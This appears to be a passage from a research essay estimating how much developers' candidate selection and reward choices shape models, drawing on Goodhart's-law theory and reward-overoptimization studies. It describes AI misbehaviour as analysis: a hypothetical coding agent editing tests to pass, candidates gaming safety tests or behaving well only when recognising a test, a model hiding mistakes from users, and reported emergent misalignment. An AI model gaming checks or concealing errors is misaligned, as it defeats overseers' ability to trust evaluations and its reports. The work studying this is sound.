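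The same contrast appears when researchers reuse a test. Arora and Zhang (2021) explain in *Rip van Winkle's Razor* that if researchers design *t* models without looking at a test and then run them all on it, the largest error in the scores grows with the square root of log *t*. If each design can depend on earlier results, the worst-case error grows with the square root of *t*. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015) provides a way to track what repeated testing reveals, by limiting how much an analyst can learn about the test data in each round. These limits add up across rounds even when each round depends on the last.

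### When one result prompts a redesign

People rarely respond to a failed test with a single binary change. The K2 Team's idea of varying the folder names is worth a great many bits when measured against random changes to the training data, which would take a very long time to produce it, but almost none when measured against what competent engineers would do once they saw the problem.

Yudkowsky writes in his essay that a solution that seems obvious to a person looks as if it took little optimization, because the person's mind finds it without noticeable effort. But the same solution is extremely improbable when measured against random noise.

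Arora and Zhang count redesign as the number of bits needed to tell an imaginary referee how to reproduce the model. The referee knows everything about machine learning up to the day the test was created, and nothing later. The description only needs to name techniques older than the test, but it must fully explain newer ones, because they may have become popular by raising scores on that test. For ResNet-152, an image classifier, the count was between 426 and 1,032 bits, depending on how they encoded English and whether they assumed the referee knew AlexNet, an earlier classifier.

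No parallel search could supply 426 bits, since it would need 2^426 models. But the count includes every new idea in the design, including any from theory that the designers would have used regardless of the test results, so it is an upper limit on how much the test could have shaped the model, and probably a loose one.

A tighter count uses a baseline in which the same team, with the same knowledge and habits, gets coin flips instead of real pass/fail results. Any particular sequence of *k* flips has a probability of 1 in 2^*k*, so real results can make a given kind of final model at most 2^*k* times more likely than coin flips would. A sweeping redesign after one failed test adds at most one bit, because a coin flip would have led the team to the same redesign half the time. The rest of the redesign's improbability comes from what the engineers know.

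Nobody can run that experiment, and even the number of answers is hard to count. Developers look at dozens of scores and read transcripts to find out what went wrong, and seldom see only a pass or fail. At one bit per character, one of Arora and Zhang's rates for English, a 300-character note about a failure could carry 300 bits, about thirty times as many as the whole 800-candidate sweep. Many of those bits may help the developers fix the real fault, so even an exact count would not measure how much of the selection favored models that merely pass.

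## How the outer loop compares with gradient descent

Even a few hundred bits per round of the outer loop is tiny compared with the information gradient descent uses. A large model trains on trillions of tokens, and each one corrects it slightly. The developers' choices still matter because the amount of information alone doesn't determine how a model behaves.

### Bits per token

During pretraining, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token and then receives the actual one. If the actual token had probability *p*, it carries −log2 *p* bits of new information. An untrained model that assigns equal probability to each of 100,000 tokens gets 16.6 bits from the first one.

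The information per token drops quickly during training. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025) estimates about 11 bits per token once a model has learned how common each token is, and about 3 bits for most of training, when it can also use the surrounding text. In Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* (2025), John Schulman puts the usual figure closer to 1 bit. Some of this information is useless outside the text it came from. For example, each digit of a character's phone number in a novel carries more than three bits.

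### One bit per attempt

Reinforcement learning for language models mostly uses policy-gradient methods. These score each attempt, or episode, once at the end and reinforce everything the model did in episodes that scored above average. If the reward is only pass or fail, an episode provides at most one bit of information, however long it is.

Schulman argues for this limit by splitting each update into two parts. One is the direction the weights would have to move to make the attempt more likely. The other is the advantage, a single number for how far the reward was above or below average. The direction depends only on the model and what it wrote, so the update can't carry more information about the reward function than the advantage does, however many weights it changes. If the advantage can take *B* values, that is at most log2 *B* bits.

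A pass-or-fail episode yields at most one bit, and only when the model passes half the time. Suppose the right answer is a single token to which the model gives a probability of 1 in 100,000. Showing it the answer provides 16.6 bits. Letting it guess and marking the guess provides about 0.0002 bits on average, because the mark is almost always "wrong". At a pass rate of one half, both methods provide one bit. The gap at low pass rates is a large part of why developers pretrain first.

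Episodes are also long. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative essay assumes that a hard reasoning problem takes at least 10,000 tokens, which gives at most 0.0001 bits per token. It assumes that the longest software tasks take about a million tokens. It concludes that reinforcement learning provides between a thousand and a million times less information per hour of training than pretraining does.

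Thinking Machines tested the idea with LoRA, a method that freezes a model and trains a small add-on to it. One experiment used about 10,000 mathematics problems with 32 attempts at each, so the rewards carried at most 320,000 bits. The smallest add-on had 3 million adjustable numbers, compared with 8 billion in the model itself, yet training it worked as well as training the full model. This result fits the one-bit account, but it would also fit a simpler explanation, that the model had already learned most of the mathematics and needed only a small change.

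Developers can lift the one-bit limit because it comes from the training design. Schulman notes that an algorithm that learned to predict its surroundings could get much more information from each episode. Developers can also score partial success or reward individual steps. A 32-bit score raises the ceiling to 32 bits per episode, although according to the Oxford essay, a model probably couldn't use more than a few of them. A pass/fail mark on every token would bring the ceiling back up to one bit per token. Developers' choices in the outer loop therefore partly determine how much information the inner loop gets from reinforcement learning.

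### A rough tally for one model

We assume a model with a trillion weights trained on ten trillion tokens, the Oxford essay's approximate figures for GPT-4, and one bit per token. For reinforcement learning, we assume a pass/fail reward and 5.3 million episodes (10,400 steps, with 32 questions per step and 16 attempts at each), the number Schulman reports for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, an early reasoning model.

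The outer-loop figures are invented but plausible. Suppose the developers go through 100 rounds, and in each they train 16 candidates and keep one. Each choice conveys at most four bits, so all the choices together convey at most 400. A more generous estimate assumes that the developers also write 1,000 characters of findings per round, at one bit per character, and act on all of them, which adds 100,000 bits over the 100 rounds.

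| Source of information | Calculation | Bits, at most |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 10^13 tokens × 1 bit | about 10^13 |
| Reinforcement learning | 5.3 million episodes × 1 bit | about 5 × 10^6 |
| Outer loop, choosing candidates | 100 rounds × 4 bits | 400 |
| Outer loop, written findings | 100 rounds × 1,000 bits | 10^5 |

The table leaves out supervised fine-tuning, which gets a signal on every token, as pretraining does. A developer who ran a hundred times as many episodes would still get about 20,000 times less information from them than from pretraining. The gap between reinforcement learning and the outer loop is less certain, because it depends on how developers use the results. The outer loop gets about 13,000 times less information than reinforcement learning if developers only pick the top scorer, but about 50 times less if they read transcripts and write down what went wrong.

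All of these numbers count information received, which differs from the amount stored in the weights. Schulman cites research in which networks could store about two bits per weight, so a trillion weights could hold about 2 × 10^12 bits, a fifth of what pretraining supplied. The Oxford essay supports its estimate of three bits per token by noting that GPT-4's weights have room for about three bits per training token. But that calculation uses the memory each weight occupies, about 30 bits. At two usable bits per weight, there is room for only 0.2 bits per token, so the close match is probably a coincidence.

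A third quantity is how improbable the finished network is. In *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, Scherlis and Belrose (2025) estimated this for Pythia 31M, a small language model with 31 million weights. They put the chance of getting a network that behaves almost identically by drawing all the weights from the distribution used to initialize them at about 1 in 10^360,000,000, or 1.2 billion bits. That is nearly 40 bits per weight and about twenty times what those weights could store.

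The true figure may well be lower. Scherlis and Belrose's method tends to underestimate how many nearby networks behave the same way, and it leaves out equivalent networks outside the region around one trained copy. They say it is unclear how close their estimate is to the truth. In any case, dividing the outer loop's 400 bits by 1.2 billion, or by 10^13, would not show how much of a model's behavior is due to the outer loop.

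### Finding networks by guessing

Researchers have also measured what gradient descent contributes by removing it. In guess-and-check, they keep drawing random weights until a network gets every training example right. This is rejection sampling, which has an outer loop but no inner loop.

Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, collected 2,000 such networks, each of which correctly labeled 16 handwritten digits as 0 or 7. Coin flips would label all 16 correctly once in 65,536 tries, so this is roughly 16 bits of selection. The guessed networks correctly labeled 82.8% of new digits, compared with 96.3% for networks trained by gradient descent on the same 16 digits.

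Chiang and colleagues had earlier found little difference between the two methods and concluded that the results depend mostly on the architecture, the way a network's parts are arranged. Peleg and Hein traced that finding to the starting weights, which were so large that gradient descent nearly stopped once it had fitted the examples. When they used the same starting weights, gradient descent reached only 83.6%.

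Gradient descent has an advantage, but guessing weights at random works surprisingly well. Sixteen labels don't contain enough information to determine what a 7 looks like. The rest must come from the architecture, which favors some patterns over others even when its weights are random.

Sixteen examples is very few, and guessing soon becomes impractical with more. Random labels would match all 600 images in a ten-category set with probability 1 in 10^600, or about 2,000 bits. *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko, 2026) used a method from physics to estimate how many networks have each combination of training and test accuracy without drawing them one by one. The networks were small, and their weights could take only two values. For the basic network on handwritten digits, the typical network that fitted all the training data compared with full-batch gradient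 descent as follows.

| Training images | Typical fitting network | Gradient descent |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 28.5% | 58.7% |
| 300 | 66.6% | 83.2% |
| 600 | 75.0% | 88.5% |

Random guessing would be right 10% of the time. Gradient descent's advantage shrank from 30 percentage points to 13.5 as the data grew, and Pakman and colleagues found a similar trend for most of their networks and for pictures of clothing. With more data, the networks that fit it become more alike, so the method used to find them matters less.

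Madhow and Wang (2026) give a theoretical reason for this in *Deep lifts*. They consider a large network of width *W* and depth *D*, with weights drawn at random from all the settings that fit *n* training examples. They prove that if a smaller network of width *w* and depth *d* could explain the data, the large network's error rate on new examples is at most about *wdWD*/*n*, ignoring logarithmic factors. The small network can be embedded in the large one in so many ways that these settings far outnumber those that fit the data but fail on new examples. Nobody could run this procedure at scale, but the result shows that an optimizer with no preference for simple solutions can still find one.

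The architecture doesn't always help, however, and its effect seems to depend on its design. Alexander, Ran-Milo and Slutzky (2025), in *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?*, prove that for a simplified kind of network, guess-and-check gets worse as the network gets wider, until gradient descent is better. Guess-and-check improves with depth in their networks, but Peleg and Hein found that extra depth hurt theirs, whichever method they used.

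None of these networks resembles a language model, and the figure for Pythia 31M suggests that guessing a language model's weights from scratch is impractical. Random guessing can work, however, when it starts from a pretrained model. In *Neural Thickets*, Gan and Isola (2026) added random noise to the weights of existing language models 5,000 times, kept the versions that scored best on a task and let them vote on each answer. With 50 voters, this mostly matched or beat standard reinforcement learning methods that used the same amount of training computation. Keeping the top 50 of 5,000, or 1%, is less than seven bits of selection. Random changes improved smaller models much less often, and they improved untrained models so rarely that finding an improvement takes a step-by-step search such as gradient descent.

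Later work has made the result less striking. Dufour, Gardès and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations*, left the weights alone and added a random bias to the model's output scores instead. This did at least as well on most reasoning tasks, so the gains can come from producing varied answers, selecting among them and voting, even if no better model exists near the original. *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026) reports a version of the experiment in which researchers made 300 noisy copies of each of 18 models and kept the 20 that scored best on grade-school mathematics. On new problems, only a fifth of the selected copies still beat the original on average.

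A few bits of selection in the outer loop can produce a useful improvement when good candidates are already common. Selection succeeded in these experiments because training or the architecture had made such candidates common. The experiments measured accuracy, so they don't show whether harmful dispositions are also common among the candidates.

### What one choice can redirect

Counting bits also seems to imply that reinforcement learning should barely work, but it does work, and *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) tries to explain why. Reinforcement learning can take a model from barely managing a task to doing it almost perfectly in a few hundred or a few thousand steps, and sometimes produces strong gains in ten steps. Training a model to reproduce its own successful attempts supplies far more bits, because every token contributes, but works less well.

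The essay's explanation is that "the objective determines, in some sense, what the bits are being used for". Most tokens in a successful attempt have little to do with why it succeeded, and learning to predict them outweighs learning from the ones that matter. A pass/fail reward carries one bit, which is entirely about success. The essay calls this explanation speculative and sets aside the possibility that the reward is wrong. It also says that a few bits are enough only when the pretrained model can already nearly do the task.

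The possibility it sets aside matters here because the outer loop chooses the objective. Suppose a company trains a coding agent on a million episodes, in 1,000 rounds of 1,000. At first, the agent edits the tests in 2% of its attempts, which always makes them pass. Its other attempts pass 40% of the time. The developers are deciding between two reward functions. Reward A gives 1 whenever the tests pass. Reward B gives 1 only when the tests pass and the agent hasn't edited them.

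In the first round, the two rewards differ on only about 20 of the 1,000 attempts. But editing the tests earns on average 0.6 more than honest work under A, and 0.4 less under B. If each round changes the natural logarithm of the odds of editing by a hundredth of that difference, and honest work keeps succeeding 40% of the time, then after 1,000 rounds the logarithm will have risen by 6 under A or fallen by 4 under B. The agent trained on A will then edit the tests in 89% of its attempts, and the agent trained on B in about one in 2,700.

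The inner loop received at most a million bits either way. The developers' binary choice supplied at most one bit, yet it determined what the agent learned from the million episodes. They could easily choose wrong. If they judge the two agents by test pass rate, they will keep A, which scores about 94% to B's 40%. A single check for edited tests would reverse the decision.

Real choices can have equally broad effects. The K2 Team's 0.25 reward for "I don't know" set the threshold for guessing on every factual question that used that reward. The choice of pretraining data has an even broader effect, because it affects trillions of tokens.

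A one-bit choice has larger consequences when more training follows it, but the limit on selection still applies. Compared with tossing a coin, choosing deliberately can at most double the chance of getting the agent that edits tests, and it cannot make an outcome likely if that outcome is rare under both options. The danger in this example comes from a flawed reward that was already on the list, which is a much more ordinary problem than a one-in-a-million candidate.

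### Evolution as a test case

People who worry about weak outer loops often point to human evolution. Natural selection acted on genes, while each brain learned from experience within its lifetime. One argument against drawing lessons for AI from this history includes an estimate of how unequal the two processes were. At two updates per second, a brain makes about 1.2 billion updates in a 20-year generation, while selection takes one small step. For most of the past, nearly everything an animal learned was lost when it died. Once human culture could pass on even one part in 10,000 of what people learned, the argument goes, knowledge accumulated about 100,000 times faster than it did through evolution.

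Those figures compare numbers of steps, but a generation of selection and half a second of learning are not steps of the same size. Still, it is hard to dispute that evolution's outer loop was far weaker than learning within a lifetime.

According to this argument, this imbalance breaks the analogy. AI developers tune small models and spend most of their computing power on one large run. They don't run billions of learning steps for every design change and then throw the learning away. Another part of the argument is that people today grew up in the modern world, so comparing them with their distant ancestors is like comparing two models trained on different data, which reveals little about how one finished model will act in a new situation.

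This imbalance makes evolution a useful comparison for the outer loop. Selection could not encode a lifetime's knowledge in the genes, but it did shape what people find pleasant or painful, and their learning then worked toward those ends. The choice between rewards A and B has the same kind of influence. This suggests that an outer loop can take billions fewer steps than the inner loop and still set the direction of learning.

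One reply to the argument compares the genome to training code, a lifetime of learning to a training run, and evolution to the developers' search over designs. Suppose a designer wants humans to leave many descendants. She gives them drives such as a liking for sugar and an aversion to injury, and adjusts these drives by watching people in the Africa of 100,000 years ago. The design does well there, although none of these people are trying to maximize their descendants. When she comes back today, she finds people eating ice cream and using birth control, even though her tests were accurate for the conditions in which she ran them.

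Optimists answer that AI developers can specify far more than the designer in the story could. A language model learns in detail from human writing what people want, and developers train it on written descriptions of how it should behave. They can also watch a model and intervene, while she was away for 5,000 generations. Skeptics respond that a system able to keep learning on its own will eventually face options that its developers never considered, and that knowing what people want doesn't guarantee acting on it.

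The comparison with evolution is weakest on the number of rounds. Evolution tested whole populations over a huge number of generations, which was enough time for elaborate drives to develop from random mutations. Developers get perhaps a hundred rounds. In that time they can still steer a model toward the wrong target, as with reward A, but probably only one that their own rewards or data had already made reachable.

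## When choosing the highest score chooses an extreme case

A test score is the sum of a model's true quality and an error. The error includes anything that changes the score without making the model better, such as lucky guesses or a loophole in the grading. Developers see only the score, so when they keep the highest scorer, they select for both quality and error. Whether testing more candidates helps depends on how often very large errors occur and whether the candidates with those errors are also the bad ones.

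### The optimizer's curse

Smith and Winkler (2006) showed in *The Optimizer's Curse* that when someone picks the best-looking of several options, the winner's score tends to be too high, as with the 20 equally good bug-fixing models. If three options are all worth zero and each estimate has an error that follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, the highest estimate is 0.85 too high on average. With 30 options, the overestimate is about two standard deviations, as *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* notes. Smith and Winkler found that the overestimate shrinks when the options differ more in true value, because the best option then needs less luck to win.

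A Bayesian remedy is to adjust each score before choosing, moving it toward what developers would have expected without the test, and moving it further when the test is noisier. This gives developers an accurate idea of what they are releasing. But if every candidate's score is equally noisy and developers had the same expectations for each, the adjustment doesn't change the ranking.

An overrated winner can still be the best candidate available, but the result is much worse if it won only because of error in its score. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) distinguish a weak form of the law, in which raising the score further stops helping, from a strong form, in which it does harm. They prove that which form occurs depends critically on the tail of the error, meaning how quickly errors become rarer as they get larger.

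### Bell-curve error

Suppose each of 1,000 candidates has a score equal to its quality plus an error. Quality and error are independent, and each follows a standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The scores then have a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. The highest of 1,000 standard normal draws averages 3.24, so the highest score averages 3.24 × 1.41, or about 4.6. Quality and error vary equally, so on average each accounts for half of that, or about 2.3.

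The winner's true quality is therefore about 2.3. The score overstates it by a factor of two, but the model is still better than about 99% of the candidates. With a perfect test, the winner's true quality would have been 3.24.

When quality and error vary by different amounts, quality's share of the winning score is its variance divided by the sum of the variances. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) proves this in an appendix. If the error's standard deviation is 2 instead of 1, the winning score averages 7.2. Only a fifth of that, about 1.4, is quality, though adding candidates still raises the winner's average quality.

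### Heavy-tailed error

A heavy-tailed distribution produces very large values far more often than a bell curve does. In the table below, only the shape of the error changes. It now follows a Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom, rescaled to a standard deviation of 1 so that the error is no larger overall than before. Each entry is the average true quality of the highest scorer.

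| Candidates | Bell-curve error | Heavy-tailed error |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 100 | 1.8 | 1.3 |
| 1,000 | 2.3 | 0.7 |
| 1,000,000 | 3.4 | 0.06 |

When error is heavy-tailed, the winner's true quality rises as the number of candidates grows to a few dozen, then falls. A typical winner among a million candidates scores about 67. No candidate has a true quality near 67, but an error that large occurs roughly once in a million draws, so the winner is the candidate with the largest error. Its true quality is close to that of a random pick.

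*When is Goodhart catastrophic* (Kwa and Thomas, 2023) explains the difference between bell curves and heavy-tailed distributions by how quickly larger values become rarer. On a bell curve, fewer than 1% of the values that are at least 4 standard deviations above average are also at least 5 above. A high score is therefore more likely to combine fairly large values of quality and error than an enormous value of just one. With heavy tails, once the error is huge, a slightly larger one is hardly any rarer, so a high score is likely to come almost entirely from one of the two.

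Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that if a score's error is independent of quality and has a sufficiently heavier tail, the average quality of candidates scoring above a threshold *t* returns to the average for all candidates as *t* rises. If the error's tail falls off faster than any exponential and quality has no upper limit, average quality above *t* instead rises without limit. The outcome depends on which tail is heavier. If extremely good candidates are more common than equally large errors, a high score mostly reflects quality.

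One reader objected to calling the first result catastrophic, since it only returns the developer to the starting point. Kwa and Thomas replied that a company has a serious problem if its alignment methods leave a model no better than an untreated one. But they agreed that independent error cannot push quality below its starting average. Heavy tails alone can therefore eliminate all the benefit of selection, but the fifth premise is that the chosen model behaves badly, and heavy tails alone don't establish that.

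### Where true reward peaked

Gao and colleagues ran the classic experiment in 2022, using GPT-3 models. They studied reward models, which learn from people's comparisons to predict which answers people will prefer. Asking people to judge every answer would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion weights, called the gold model, in place of human judges. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained smaller proxy reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion weights, on those labels. Finally, they optimized answers against a proxy and tracked the scores the gold model gave them.

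The gold score rose at first and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising. Let *d* be the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model. The curves that fitted the gold score were

- best of N: *d*(α − β*d*)
- reinforcement learning: *d*(α − β ln *d*)

where α and β depend on the proxy. Setting the slope to zero puts the best-of-N peak at *d* = α/(2β) and the reinforcement learning peak at *d* = e^(α/β − 1). The best-of-N curve is back at its starting level at twice the peak distance, or four times the divergence. If true reward peaked at 10 candidates, the gain would be gone by about 700. The researchers chose the best-of-N formula from data on up to 1,000 answers, and it went on to predict the results for up to 60,000.

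One riddle in the paper is "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Among 10 answers, the proxy scored a sponge highest, and the gold model gave it 0.48. Among 100, the proxy scored a rambling sentence about a tornado highest, and the gold score fell to −0.34. Among 30,000, the proxy's highest-scoring answer was a pothole, with a gold score of 0.55. The gold model is itself a proxy, so the experiment does not capture the gap between a label and what people actually want.

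Independent bell-curve error cannot produce this rise and fall. Gao and colleagues attribute α partly to ordinary noise and β mostly to the proxy failing on unfamiliar answers. If longer answers are usually better in the training data, a proxy may learn to always score longer answers higher, and strong selection then picks answers that are far too long. Larger proxies had a smaller β, so true reward fell more slowly.

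Heavy tails could also explain the fall, so Kwa and colleagues looked for them in two open reward models. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens and 16,000 sequences written by a language model, and also searched directly for text with extreme scores. The scores mostly looked like a bell curve, with one ambiguous case. They concluded that dependence is the more likely explanation, meaning that the answers with the largest errors tend to be bad.

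### When the largest errors belong to the worst candidates

Dependence between quality and error does not always produce a turning point. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) shows that when the two jointly follow a bell curve and quality varies more than error, dependence changes only how fast quality rises with the score. The paper then constructs a case in which poor options tend to have the largest, heavy-tailed errors. In that case, raising the threshold drives quality to its minimum.

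Even well-behaved errors can cause trouble if they affect only some candidates. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which quality is standard normal and the test is perfect, except for candidates within one standard deviation of average, whose scores have a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 2. The test is unbiased at every level of quality, but the highest scores go to these middling candidates. The paper gives the limit of their average quality as 0. It should be 1, the top of the middling range, but in either case selection stops producing better models.

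A small hidden group of candidates can make choosing the highest score dangerous for a developer. Suppose that, in the bell-curve example, one candidate in 1,000 has a true quality of −3 but scores 7 because it games the test. A pool of 10 candidates has a 1% chance of including one like this. A pool of 1,000 has a 63% chance, and if it does include one, the gaming candidate will almost certainly win. The average quality of the winner from a pool of 1,000 is therefore about −1, which is worse than picking at random.

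The errors in this example are not heavy-tailed in the mathematical sense, because no error exceeds a bell-curve error by more than a fixed amount. That definition concerns the distribution's behavior at infinity, but a developer with 1,000 candidates only needs to know whether the one-in-a-thousand candidate has a large error and bad quality.

### What later work changed

Later work has supported the finding that true reward rises and then falls. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning curve also fits methods that train on people's preferences without a separate reward model. In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) proved that under common conditions, as the number of answers grows, true reward either keeps moving in one direction or changes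 direction exactly once. Since it may keep rising, an imperfect proxy does not always lead to a fall.

*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) also accounts for the amount of data used to train the proxy. The gold model had 70 billion weights, and the proxies had up to 4 billion and were trained on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The best achievable true reward grew roughly with the square root of either the logarithm of the number of comparisons or the KL divergence, whichever was smaller. Ignoring constants, going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises that reward by only about 40%. For the outer loop, this suggests that a test built on little information can usefully guide only a little selection, however many candidates the developer trains.

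Retraining the proxy during optimization also helps. Gao and colleagues calculated that dividing reinforcement learning into *k* rounds, with a new reward model for each, should add β*d* ln *k* to the final gold score. Each doubling of *k* adds the same amount, so each additional round adds less than the one before. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, also reports that retraining reward models on new feedback slows the decline, with diminishing gains. The formula assumes that each new reward model is as sound as the last, and retraining does not reduce ordinary noise.

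Other fixes change how the winner is chosen. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) subtracts a penalty from the scores of unusual answers. In its experiments, the performance of ordinary best-of-N selection rose and then fell as the number of answers grew, while the penalized version kept improving. The method relies on recognizing unusual answers, and recognizing an unusual disposition in a whole model would be harder.

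### Taking the highest score or the first to pass

A developer can avoid much of this problem by setting a fixed bar and releasing the first candidate that scores above it, though this gives up some quality when the error follows a bell curve. If one candidate in ten clears the bar, the released model's quality in the earlier examples averages 1.2 with bell-curve error and 1.3 with heavy-tailed error, however many candidates failed first. Releasing the highest scorer of 1,000 candidates instead gives an average of 2.3 with bell-curve error but only 0.7 with heavy-tailed error.

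It also lowers the chance of releasing a candidate from the hidden group from 63% to about 1%. Candidates in this group game the test and always pass, but they make up only about 1% of the candidates that pass.

A candidate chosen because its score clears a bar set above zero will still tend to be worse than its score suggests, which Marks (2013) calls the satisficer's curse. In the bell-curve example, the first candidate to clear the bar scores 2.5 on average, twice its true quality. A very strict bar also brings back the original problem. If only one candidate in 1,000 can clear it, average quality under heavy-tailed error drops to about 0.5.

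Real release decisions mix the two rules. Developers often keep the model that scores highest on capability benchmarks, and *Tulu 3* describes choosing among fine-tuning runs this way. Safety tests work more like a bar, because developers usually want to know whether a model is acceptable. A company might therefore drop the candidates that fail its safety tests and release the most capable of the rest.

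Khattar, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking*, tested almost exactly this rule on simulated robots. At each decision, a robot's control model proposed several actions, and a deliberately flawed simulator predicted their results. Their version of the rule discarded every action predicted to be unsafe, then took the remaining one predicted to make the most progress. The number of decisions in which it picked an action that was actually unsafe rose from 95 with 5 proposals to 161 with 75. Part of the increase may have arisen because the count left out decisions where no proposal looked safe, which should happen less often with more proposals.

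Choosing among more proposals was still slightly better overall under a rule that weighed safety against progress. Across 60 tasks and three kinds of simulator flaw, going from 1 proposal to 75 raised safe completions from 43.8% to 47.0% and lowered violations from 10.3% to 9.1%. With a perfect simulator, violations would have fallen to 4.5%. But certain tasks got much worse, including one where violations rose from 40% to 80%. The researchers chose that task to illustrate the problem, and it had only ten episodes at each setting.

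### Measuring the error of a safety test

The fifth premise is true when some candidates within the developer's reach score far higher than their quality justifies and are also worse than average. Their inflated scores get them selected, and their low quality makes that harmful. A test can be imperfect without either condition being true.

Nobody appears to have measured either condition for safety tests across a population of trained models. Kwa and colleagues measured the scores that reward models gave to text, not the errors in those scores. Majka and El-Mhamdi point out that in real settings nobody can observe the goal or the error directly, and they call for studies of how common heavy tails are in practice.

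Many safety tests report a failure rate, which cannot go below zero. This limits the error, and Kwa and colleagues note that a bounded score prevents the kind of catastrophe they describe. But harm outside the test has no such limit. If many candidates reach zero failures, the score cannot be used to distinguish a sound model from one that behaves well only when it recognizes the test, so the developer chooses between them based on whatever they look at next.

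To measure the conditions directly, a developer would have to train hundreds of candidates, run the usual safety tests on each, and independently check how each behaves outside those tests. If one model in a thousand games the tests, even a set of 300 candidates would have only about a 26% chance of including one.

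## Whether a few bits can decide a model's dispositions

Picking the top scorer of 1,000 candidates applies about ten bits of selection. Those bits can change how the released model behaves in untested situations only if the candidates already differ in the relevant disposition and their test scores correlate with it.

Animal breeders have a formula that combines the two. When disposition and score jointly follow a bell curve, choosing the highest score changes the average disposition by

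*i* × *r* × σ

Here σ is the standard deviation of the disposition among candidates, *r* is its correlation with the score, and *i* is how many standard deviations the best of N scores typically lies above average. The value of *i* is about 1.8 for 16 candidates and 3.2 for 1,000. Extra candidates make no difference if they all have the same disposition (σ is zero) or if the test is unrelated to the disposition (*r* is zero).

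Some dispositions are all-or-nothing. Suppose one training run in 1,000 produces a model that hides its mistakes from users. A developer who trains 1,024 candidates has a 64% chance of getting at least one such model. If hiding mistakes always raises the score enough to win, the developer also has a 64% chance of releasing one, compared with 0.1% for a random pick. If hiding mistakes doesn't affect the score, the chance stays at 0.1%. If the recipe never produces such a model, the developer could get one only by changing the recipe, no matter how many candidates they train.

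### A 26-byte change

*Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) tested how small a useful change to a model can be. Its method, TinyLoRA, is a much smaller version of the LoRA add-on. For each weight matrix in the model, TinyLoRA finds the two directions in which the matrix acts most strongly, then adds a fixed random mixture of them, scaled by a trained number. Groups of matrices share a number, so 13 numbers can adjust every layer of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which has 7.6 billion weights.

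At 16 bits each, the 13 numbers take up 26 bytes. Reinforcement learning on GSM8K, a set of math word problems, raised the model's accuracy from 76% to 91%, while supervised training on worked solutions reached only 83% with an add-on of the same size. Morris and colleagues suggest that supervised training also pushes the add-on to store a worked solution's incidental details, which fits the earlier account of few but well-aimed bits. In reinforcement learning, details that don't affect the reward tend to cancel out over repeated attempts.

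That account also works only if pretraining has already brought the skill within reach. Programs that learned video games from scratch needed enormous amounts of play. Morris and colleagues suspect that the knowledge was already in the model and that training mainly changed the style of its answers, for example by making them longer.

The jump from 76% probably overstates the gain. In another comparison in the same paper, the model scored 88.2% on GSM8K before training and 91.8% after training 13 numbers. The improvement is clearer across six mathematics benchmarks, where the average rose from 40.3% to 50.1%, and training every weight reached 55.2%. Llama models barely improved with fewer than five numbers. Qwen models may have seen similar problems during pretraining.

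Twenty-six bytes is 208 bits, but that is the length of the result, not the amount of selection that produced it. The code for a four-digit lock is about 13 bits long, yet finding it by trial and error takes 5,000 tries on average. In the GSM8K experiment, training went through 7,500 problems three times with four attempts at each, so one run used 90,000 pass-or-fail rewards. The researchers also compared seven learning rates, averaging over three seeds, for a total of about 1.9 million rewards for one size of add-on. The length of the result can also overstate the amount of selection. If half of all possible settings worked, finding one would take a single bit of selection, though writing it down would still take 208.

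Kulkarni, Sartor and colleagues (2026) found in *How Low Can You Go* that the search can be much shorter. They dropped gradient descent and tuned as few as one to four TinyLoRA numbers using only the model's score. Their software tried a setting, counted how many problems the model solved, and used a statistical model of all the results so far to choose the next setting. On models with 7 to 8 billion weights, the search passed reinforcement learning's final accuracy after about 2,000 answers on average, compared with 101,000 for reinforcement learning. The comparison somewhat favors the search, because the search could directly optimize the kind of answer the test measured and reinforcement learning could not.

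Two thousand pass-or-fail answers carry at most 2,000 bits, an amount the outer loop could easily supply. Developers also adjust a few settings that have broad effects, such as the learning rate or the share of mathematics in the data, and a search over these could plausibly change a model a great deal. But Kulkarni and colleagues were searching for accuracy, which their test measured directly, whereas a developer has no such score for a hidden disposition.

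### Choosing among characters

Dispositions may also take few bits to change if the model already contains them. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) argue in *The Persona Selection Model* that a language model learns during pretraining to simulate many characters, or personas, because predicting text requires modeling the people in it. Post-training then selects and refines one character, the Assistant, whose traits largely determine how the finished product behaves.

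Proponents of the persona account cite emergent misalignment as their main evidence. In emergent misalignment, training on a narrow kind of bad behavior makes a model behave badly in general. Models trained to write insecure code have expressed a wish to harm people. On the persona account, this training makes the Assistant more like a character who would write insecure code without being asked. When the training prompts explicitly request insecure code, writing it implies nothing bad about the Assistant, and the broad misalignment mostly does not appear. Researchers who looked inside GPT-4o found a pattern of activity that grew stronger in misaligned versions. They could increase or reduce the misbehavior by adjusting this pattern, which also responded to quotes from morally questionable characters in pretraining text.

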